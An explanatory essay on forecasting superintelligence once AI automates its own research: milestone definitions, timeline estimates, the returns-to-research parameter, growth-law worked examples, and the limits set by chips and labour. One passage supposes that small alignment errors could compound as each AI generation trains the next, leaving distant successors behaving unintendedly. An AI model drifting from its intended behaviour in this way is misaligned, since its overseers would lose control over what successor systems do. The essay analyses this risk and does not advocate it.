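# Artificial superintelligence after automated AI research: why forecasters treat the period after 2028 as unpredictable

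## What is said to be unpredictable, and from when

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Many forecasters expect ASI to arrive through automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the next round of research better. Several expect this process to start in 2027 or 2028, and some add that nobody can say much about the years after that.

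In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, but the essay rests mostly on public evidence. Clark wrote that if this happens, "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

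Clark's 60% is itself a forecast about 2028. The period that is hard to forecast begins when AI takes over its own development, whatever year that happens. It would start in 2027 if AI did so then, but if that takes until 2035, the years before it are presumably about as forecastable as AI has been so far.

Clark's figure for 2027 is half his figure for 2028 because research seems to need some creativity, and in May AI systems had not shown it in a major way. They could do most of the engineering, and Clark thinks AI advances mainly through engineering, by scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and repeating. The doubt about creativity has since weakened. Benjamin Todd notes in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. However, Clark had warned that mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI,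 so these results don't establish that AI has the creativity needed for AI research.

If no AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark expects this to have revealed "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people will have to invent something new before AI can go further. That conclusion seems hasty, because a shortage of chips or a decision by the companies to slow down could also cause the delay. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, is more careful, allowing that progress may stall either because scaling up stops teaching models good judgment or because chip factories and power grids cannot keep up. Clark and Favaro think a stall is unlikely in either case.

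### The milestones

A lot of apparent disagreement about dates comes from people dating different things. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can do, is the worst offender. The authors of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly gave the term up and defined a series of narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might take over AI research. Its main milestones, with the tests it attaches to them, are:

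- An automated coder is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test is whether the AI, running on 5% of the company's computing power, could get the coding done as fast as today's human coders would without AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, this takes research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running and learning from them. In the 2025 model the AI has to match a research staff whose every member is as good as the company's best, and it gets 1% of the company's computing power for the purpose.
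- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. With three months' preparation and the resources of a large technology company, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.
- A superintelligence, on this scale, is above the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are above the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

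For an intermediate milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, the forecasters spell out what "twice as much" means. They express each level of ability as a number of standard deviations, *s*, above the median researcher at a leading AI company. An AI reaches the milestone when

*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × (*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)).

The median is defined as zero, so the AI must be three times as far above the median as the top human is. Suppose the top human is at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI must then be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. In a normal distribution, roughly one person in 10²⁰ would score that high, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so forecasters have no example to reason from.

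Four more terms describe the process. AI research automation means that AI systems do the work of building better AI, up to the point where no human researchers are needed. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, which are then better at making further improvements. Anthropic uses that phrase only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. An intelligence explosion occurs if the loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating for a time. Takeoff is the transition from automated AI research to superintelligence, at any speed.

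Clark's event does not quite match any of the AI Futures Project's milestones. It is probably easier to reach than a superhuman AI researcher, since an AI could build its successor without being better at the job than the best people. Clark says that even fairly uncreative systems could push themselves forward, only more slowly. This weakens the link between the event and an unpredictable future, because a company could pass Clark's milestone and see no dramatic acceleration for some time.

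### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the upper milestones is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

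Good also offered a date, which proved wrong. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions. His argument, however, does not depend on whether the machine arrives in 2000, 2028 or 2100.

Good's argument also leaves the speed of improvement open. It establishes that a better designer can produce a better design, but not how much better, how long each round takes, or whether the next improvement gets harder faster than the designers get more capable. Present-day forecasters have also relaxed the starting condition. Good's machine beats people at everything, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs to beat them only at AI research and could be mediocre at, for example, law. This makes the starting condition easier to meet, but the strength of the feedback loop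 remains as uncertain as before.

### Four questions in one word

People who call the period after automation unpredictable may mean that it is hard to predict when AI will take over AI research, how fast progress will go after that, where it will stop, or what the resulting systems and the societies around them will do. A forecaster can know a fair amount about one of these questions and almost nothing about another.

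The date is the best studied. Forecasters have benchmarks, company data and more than half a century of earlier predictions to work from, and events will eventually settle the question. People still misunderstand each other, because "timelines" can refer to different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates six of them, including the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, the time until humans are out of the loop in AI research, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be weeks or years apart.

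Forecasters have modeled how quickly AI could reach superintelligence, but they have little evidence to check their models against. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025, some runs went from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration died out, and superintelligence came only once more computing power was available.

Forecasters pay the least attention to where progress stops. The same group's model includes a ceiling, so that progress levels off as AI nears the limits of intelligence, but nobody has measured those limits. The group found that the ceiling usually has little effect on how long it takes to reach superintelligence, so not knowing where it lies may not matter much for the first few years, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the world looks like afterwards.

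People most often give up on forecasting when the question is what the systems and societies will do. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that nobody can foresee what a mind much smarter than their own will do. Clark gives a more mundane reason for worry. Suppose a method for keeping AI systems to their intended behaviour is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI trains the next. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. Real errors may not compound so regularly, and better systems might correct some of them, but the calculation shows how a fault too small to notice in today's models could determine how their distant successors behave. Favaro and Clark say that whether and how the alignment problem gets solved is one of the things they are least certain about.

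Favaro and Clark are less pessimistic about predicting some parts of society. They point out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward from the date set in the constitution. These delays would remain even if AI research ran at the speed of computers, so at least some predictions about the period look safe. However, they say they cannot predict what happens where fast AI research meets slow institutions.

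### Wide uncertainty and no basis at all

People can forecast a very uncertain event by assigning probabilities to its possible outcomes. For example, they can't know which number a fair die will land on, but they can give each number a one-in-six chance.

Forecasts of AI dates are mostly wide but still useful. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance that it would do so by the middle of 2032, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. The outer dates are nearly sixty years apart, but a government can still use the forecast to justify spending some money on preparing for 2027 without basing all its plans on that date. Other people can score the forecast later, and forecasters can revise it as evidence arrives. Within a year, the group moved its dates much earlier because of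 new estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

Having no basis for a forecast is worse, since it means a forecaster cannot list the main possible outcomes, or can list them but has no good reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another. Forecasts of takeoff speed are closer to this situation than forecasts of the date. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the same post that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the model's parameter values, and that not much evidence would arrive in the coming year. If forecasters disagree about which model to use, a probability distribution from any one model understates how uncertain they should be.

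By "nearly-impossible-to-forecast", Clark could mean that reasonable estimates of the speed of progress vary widely, from months to decades, which the published models support. He could also mean that no probability anyone puts on events after automation is better grounded than any other. That claim is far stronger and needs a separate argument for each of the four questions.

### Current dates

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

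Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the update but worries that some people are overdoing it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". The forecasting group Sentinel has also moved its forecast for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered the wave of revisions for the defence press.

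Two founders of the AI company DeepMind have forecast when AGI will arrive, but they define it differently. Shane Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks one would expect of a typical person. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This is only a modest change, as the AI Futures Project records that Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2001. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The "Einstein Test" Hassabis proposes for it, which few humans would pass, is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general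 relativity.

The outlier is a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events), who answered questions between 20 April and 11 May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

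| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor with no human involved | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
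| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI: human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | In two to three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
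| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts refer to different milestones. An AI could outdo every AI researcher inside one company years before anyone sells an affordable system that outdoes good accountants, editors and architects. The panel was also asked whether and when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would exist. It answered half a year before the November revisions.

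Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI is a fairly close match for the panel's AGI. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, which together give roughly 20% by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give 35 to 65% before 2028, so at most one of the two groups can be well calibrated. The panel's 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives this century, and without that assumption it would fall later in the 2050s.

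### Why progress may change pace around 2030 anyway

Todd gives a separate reason to expect a break, which does not require AI to take over research. AI has improved because its makers have applied rapidly growing amounts of computing power and research labour to it, and neither can keep growing at recent rates much beyond 2030. Todd first published this argument in March 2025, and the figures below come from the 80,000 Hours article as updated in October 2026.

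The computing power available for training and running AI about triples each year. Money is not yet the main obstacle. Large technology companies are already paying for data centres that could train a model in 2028 with 100 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which Todd thinks companies could afford if AI revenue also reaches trillions.

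Chip production is harder to expand. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes all the leading AI chips. For years, AI chip production could grow faster than total chip production by taking capacity from mobile phones, but AI chips now fill around half of the most advanced production lines. After one more doubling, growth depends on new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks ASML, at full capacity, might support only about 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3). A ninefold increase would then take nearly five years, compared with two years when computing power triples annually. Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years.

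Even if sales of AI chips stay at current levels, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would take at least 40%.

Research labour has a similar limit. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady pace of progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. No company can grow tenfold many more times before it runs out of talented people to hire, and Todd expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s. Slower growth in computing power would also slow research, because researchers need it for experiments. If growth in both slows dramatically, two years' worth of progress could take five to seven.

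Either AI becomes good enough to pay for its own expansion and do its own research before these limits bind, or progress slows. Todd expects this to be decided around 2028 to 2032. Either outcome makes forecasting harder, since most AI forecasts extend a trend that has been steady partly because inputs grew steadily. Once inputs stop growing steadily, progress will stay on the old trend only if automation happens to add about as much as the shortages take away.

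The argument also helps explain why distributions like Lifland's put a lot of probability on the next few years but have a tail running past 2085. Discovery is most likely while inputs are growing fastest, so if no AI can take over research by the early 2030s, the chance of one arriving in any given year after that goes down.

It is less clear how sharp the slowdown would be. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the going rate for it. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on new plant and equipment in five years, and an industry earning trillions could pay for far more. The slowdown therefore seems more likely to be spread over several years. Events have not yet tested the argument, since the slowdown is not expected before 2028. In October, Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated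 it* that the main drivers of progress had so far held up as predicted in the original article, but that the article's figures for AI capabilities had mostly been too low.

Barring a major pause, Todd estimates about a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years. Todd gives another 30% to a middle case, in which progress starts to slow around 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036. The last 30% is for all other outcomes, including decades in which AI automates a great deal but the world otherwise looks fairly normal. Todd adds that these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

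## The feedback loop, and how small differences in it change the outcome

If AI takes over AI research before chips and people run short, how fast AI then improves depends mainly on the strength of the recursive self-improvement loop. People who study this loop usually assume the number of chips stays fixed. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can run better software on the chips it already owns, so the loop could repeat many times before any new hardware arrives. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, and the tools around a model.

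Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he breaks the loop into three steps.

Better software first yields more research labour. If an improvement halves the computing power each copy of an AI needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Other improvements make each copy faster or cleverer, and modellers convert those into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. The workforce would be large from the start. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would probably rise to many millions within a few years.

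More labour then increases research effort, but less than proportionally, because experiments also require chips, which the loop does not supply.

Finally, more effort yields better software. But researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, and improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

### The growth law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for how research turns into better technology across a whole economy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied it to software in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Write *S* for the level of software and *E* for research effort. The growth rate of software is then

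(1/*S*) × d*S*/d*t* = θ × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, and multiplies it by about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better.

The ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research, matters most. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At *r* = 0.5, for example, effort must double twice for software to double once.

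While humans do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, effort grows in proportion to software, so *E* = *cS* for some constant *c*. Putting this into the formula gives

growth rate = constant × *S*^(λ − β).

If *r* is above 1, λ is larger than β, and the growth rate rises as software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls.

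Forethought gives a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AIs on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, two AIs finish the second doubling in a month and a half. Each later doubling is faster still, and the whole infinite series would be over within eight months.

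Research gets harder in both versions, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the slowing one, which has an *r* of about 0.63. The accelerating version has an *r* of about 1.7.

### Why the formula reaches infinity

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling is shorter than the one before. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, infinitely many fit into a finite period. For example, if the first takes three months and each later one takes 0.707 times as long as the one before, the formula gives an infinite level of software after 3/(1 − 0.707), or about 10.2 months.

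No real system can follow the formula to infinity. In this example the 21st doubling takes about two hours and the 41st takes seven and a half seconds, which is too short to run an experiment, let alone train a model. Forethought also notes that signals cross a chip at a limited speed, and that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. So the formula must stop applying at some point before it reaches infinity, but we can't tell from the formula where that point is. Growth might level off after a tenfold improvement or a trillionfold one, and the early part of the curve would look much the same in both cases.

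*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, makes the same point about finite systems in general. Friction usually slows growth long before any singularity, turning the hyperbola into an S-shaped curve. According to the report, the point at which this would happen to automated AI research is unknown.

### The population that was due to become infinite in November 2026

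People have extrapolated a hyperbola before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted one to the size of the human population, using 24 estimates that ran from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at keeping itself alive. The growth rate should then rise with the number of people. Their fitted formula was very nearly

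population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year).

The population doubles whenever the time left before the date in the formula halves. That date works out as Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. But the formula fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years.

The formula also kept working for longer than most forecasts do. Umpleby's 1987 piece in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell below the curve around 2000. The formula gives 26 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was under 8 billion. When that day came last month, the population was a little over 8 billion.

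Alexander (2019), in *1960*, traces the break in the curve to the 1960s, when population growth slowed. In the earlier feedback loop, more people had meant more inventions, which allowed the world to support more people. Then people in richer societies chose to have fewer children, and better technology stopped producing a larger population. *End of the world in 2026?* offers another explanation, that the model lacks any term for finite resources. The model does lack one, but hunger did not cause the break.

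The loop had broken decades before the total population fell below the curve. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by about 1.6% a year in 1965 and 2.7% a year in 1990. Actual growth peaked at around 2% in the 1960s and then declined, but because the population had started above the curve, it stayed above it for another thirty years. Someone who checked only the total in 1990 would have concluded that the theory still held.

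Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refits the human population curve with data up to 2023 and finds a period of hyperbolic growth beginning around 1700, with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2030. Since the population cannot become infinite, a close fit to centuries of data gives little assurance that the process behind the data will continue.

Alexander suggests that AI could repair the broken link by letting people turn money into researchers without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. The new loop would depend on companies choosing to keep using their AI labour for research, much as the old one depended on parents choosing to have children.

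### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software after automation takes three months. Under the growth law, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, and with λ = 1 this equals 2^(1/*r* − 1). Call this factor *q*. The time for *n* doublings is

3 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*n*−1)) = 3 × (*q*^*n* − 1)/(*q* − 1) months,

or simply 3*n* months when *r* is 1. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and twenty make it about a million times better.

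| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 43 months | 11 years 5 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years 2 months | 41 years |

At *r* = 2 the tenth doubling takes four days, and at *r* = 0.9 it takes six months. A thousandfold improvement takes under a year at *r* = 2 and three and a half years at *r* = 0.9. For a millionfold improvement, the gap is more than a decade.

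At first the paths are hard to tell apart. The first two doublings take 5.7 months in a loop with an *r* of 1.2 and 6.2 months in one with an *r* of 0.9. To know which path it was on, a company half a year into automated research would have to detect a difference of about 17 days in a quantity that nobody can measure that precisely.

Measuring *r* beforehand is no easier. The best data on *r* for any kind of software come from a chess program, and even for that program Epoch AI reports a standard error of 0.15. The values 0.9 and 1.2 are only two standard errors apart, so an ordinary margin of error includes both a millionfold improvement in about two years and one that takes more than eleven.

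The example exaggerates the spread somewhat, because research does not run perfectly in parallel. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, so a smaller λ brings every path closer to steady exponential growth. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.3 in place of λ, to allow for both duplicated work and the fixed supply of chips for experiments. With their value, ten doublings take about 20 months at *r* = 2, 26 at 1.2, 30 at 1 and 33 at 0.9, a much smaller spread than in the example. The gap still widens with more doublings. Twenty take 27 months at *r* = 2 and over six years at *r* = 0.9. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on how much parallel researchers get in each other's way, so the value that determines how much *r* matters is largely a guess.

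Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the mean or median forecast may then be of little use for making decisions. For example, a forecaster might think that *r* is equally likely to be 2, 1.2 or 0.5, with λ = 1. Twenty doublings would then take 10 months, 25 months or about 260,000 years, respectively. The median is 25 months and the mean is about 87,000 years. Neither tells a government how long it has, because the median does not reflect the one-in-three chance that the improvement never comes in any practical sense, and the mean matches none of the three cases.

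### Estimates of *r*

Although *r* matters most after automation, people can try to measure it now, while humans do the research. They count how many times software efficiency has doubled and divide by how many times cumulative research effort has doubled.

The data for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, are the closest to ideal. The engine's developers record how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. Epoch measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. Its estimate was 0.83, just below the threshold of 1, but the standard error is large enough that the true value could be above 1.

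The data for other fields is much poorer. Epoch had only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field, and it used the number of authors publishing on the subject as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, efficiency of training | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficient use of data | 1.6 |
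| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| The whole US economy, for comparison | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Software research clearly has higher returns than research in general. It is less clear whether those returns exceed 1, because the answer depends on which estimate one trusts. Epoch puts the most weight on chess because the data are best. Forethought puts more on computer vision because it uses the same kind of machine learning as today's AI, which the chess algorithms studied did not. Both choices are reasonable, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1. The computer vision range alone includes both a loop that fades and one that explodes. In the worked example, twenty doublings take 41 years at 0.8 and nine months at 2.4.

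None of these fields is quite the right one, so everyone adjusts the figures. Eth and Davidson raised theirs because historical data on training efficiency don't include improvements made after a model's main training, or new abilities that older models lacked at any price. Each might double *r*, which led them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between about 0.5 and 2, because researchers made past software gains while they had more and more chips to experiment on.

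Davidson and Houlden worked through similar adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to find algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
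| Returns worsen as the easy gains go, up to 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found that it doubled every sixteen months, but looked at a fixed level of performance, which mostly excluded tricks that work only on larger machines.

The final *r* of 1.2 is less precise than it looks. To adjust for more capable models, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 as a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 gives an *r* of about 1.0, and ten doublings in the worked example take 28 months. Using 2.5 gives an *r* of 1.5, and they take 13 months. The table has four other adjustments, and Davidson and Houlden allow for the uncertainty with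 a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that *r* is above 1.

More recent data have not settled whether *r* is above the threshold of 1, because two reasonable measures of research effort give answers on either side of it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for language models. When they measured research effort by published papers, even the low end of their 90% range was above 1. They also used staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual terms, computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 and staff at about 0.85, while software efficiency for language models in general improved at about 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on computing power, research input grew at about 1.15, which makes *r* roughly 0.96. Ho and Whitfill add that if the number of chips for experiments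 stopped growing, these estimates would fall by a factor of three, to well below 1.

Both measures of effort leave a lot out. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind them. OpenAI's staff figures exclude the university research the company learned from. If academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, total effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's figures imply, and the true *r* is higher than 0.96.

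Research labour and hardware have grown together for years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much each has improved algorithms. The post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* assumes that algorithms get three to four times better each year while research labour roughly doubles and hardware quadruples. If labour caused all of the improvement, *r* would be between about 1.6 and 2. If hardware caused all of it, more labour would achieve almost nothing.

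The growth law itself may also not apply here. Jones wrote it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply effort by orders of magnitude in a few years. The law puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill also point out that these models mostly describe AI becoming more numerous, while people who worry about an intelligence explosion have in mind AI becoming more intelligent. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay coherent for a paragraph, would not achieve much. Nobody knows how many average researchers one much cleverer researcher is worth, and the answer could raise or lower *r* substantially.

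Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover. This seems clearly better than adjusting old data again. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about such experiments, because any run in the next year or two would mostly use AI that cannot yet do the whole research job. Returns may diminish for that AI even if they would not for AI that can do the whole job.

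### What the simulations give

Davidson and Houlden simulated the loop many times, drawing four uncertain numbers at random for each run, and counted how often different outcomes occurred. The four numbers are *r*, the exponent (around 0.3) that determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, the size of the initial jump when AI takes over, and the distance to the limits of software.

To estimate the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Simple economics suggests that software progress would then be about 15 times faster. The extra speed contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra copies only 2.8, because copies duplicate each other's work. Surveys of AI researchers implied jumps of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8, with a range from 2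 to 32, because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the limits of efficiency by comparing AI with human brains. A person uses roughly 10²⁴ computing operations in 30 years of learning, and they assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take about 10²⁸. That leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude, give or take two. Brains are also below the limit of efficiency, because they take in little data for their size and evolution had to build them out of slow cells. Davidson and Houlden allowed another four to ten orders of magnitude for this, for a total of six to sixteen, and they admit that this involved a fair amount of guesswork. One of them, replying to comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider, which would raise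 the probability of very dramatic explosions.

In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. A loop that starts at the median value of 1.2 therefore stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the limit, so it never reaches the formula's infinity.

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
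|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. The years in the table count progress from all sources. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. The simulation adds no computing power, so three years' worth of total progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

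To fit that into one year, software has to improve six times faster than before on average. Under the range Davidson and Houlden chose, there is about a 60% chance that the initial jump alone exceeds a factor of six, which is close to the 57% in the table. So the headline result probably depends more on the initial jump than on the loop. The loop matters more for the 18%, since ten years of progress in one year requires *r* to stay high for a long time and the limits to be far away.

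For the same reason, progress could still be fast for a while with an *r* below 1. Forethought describes a case where *r* is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress, which people living through it could easily mistake for an intelligence explosion. The second year brings one and a half years' worth, and the third brings one.

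The results also depend on how the simulation begins. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, largely because this version starts earlier, when *r* is higher and the limits are further off. Davidson and Houlden call the simulation a back-of-the-envelope calculation and would trust at most one significant figure. They are more confident in the broad conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

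Even that conclusion assumes that no company pauses for safety checks and that greater computing efficiency keeps making AI more capable at the rate it has so far. Other researchers expect different outcomes from the same loop. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden also estimate that the central forecast in *AI 2027* is faster than about 80% of their own simulations.

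Davidson returned to the question in November 2026, after new evidence on how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely, but writes, "It could still go either way."

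## What could slow or stop the loop

A loop with an *r* above 1 can still stall. Besides researchers, AI research needs chips, data and time, and better software does not automatically supply more of these. People who doubt an intelligence explosion will happen usually argue that one of the three will run short.

### Experiment compute

Researchers can seldom tell in advance whether an idea is good, so they test it by training a model with it. Experiment compute is the computing power they use for these tests, rather than for training the final model. A company that suddenly gained a million automated researchers would have no more experiment compute than before.

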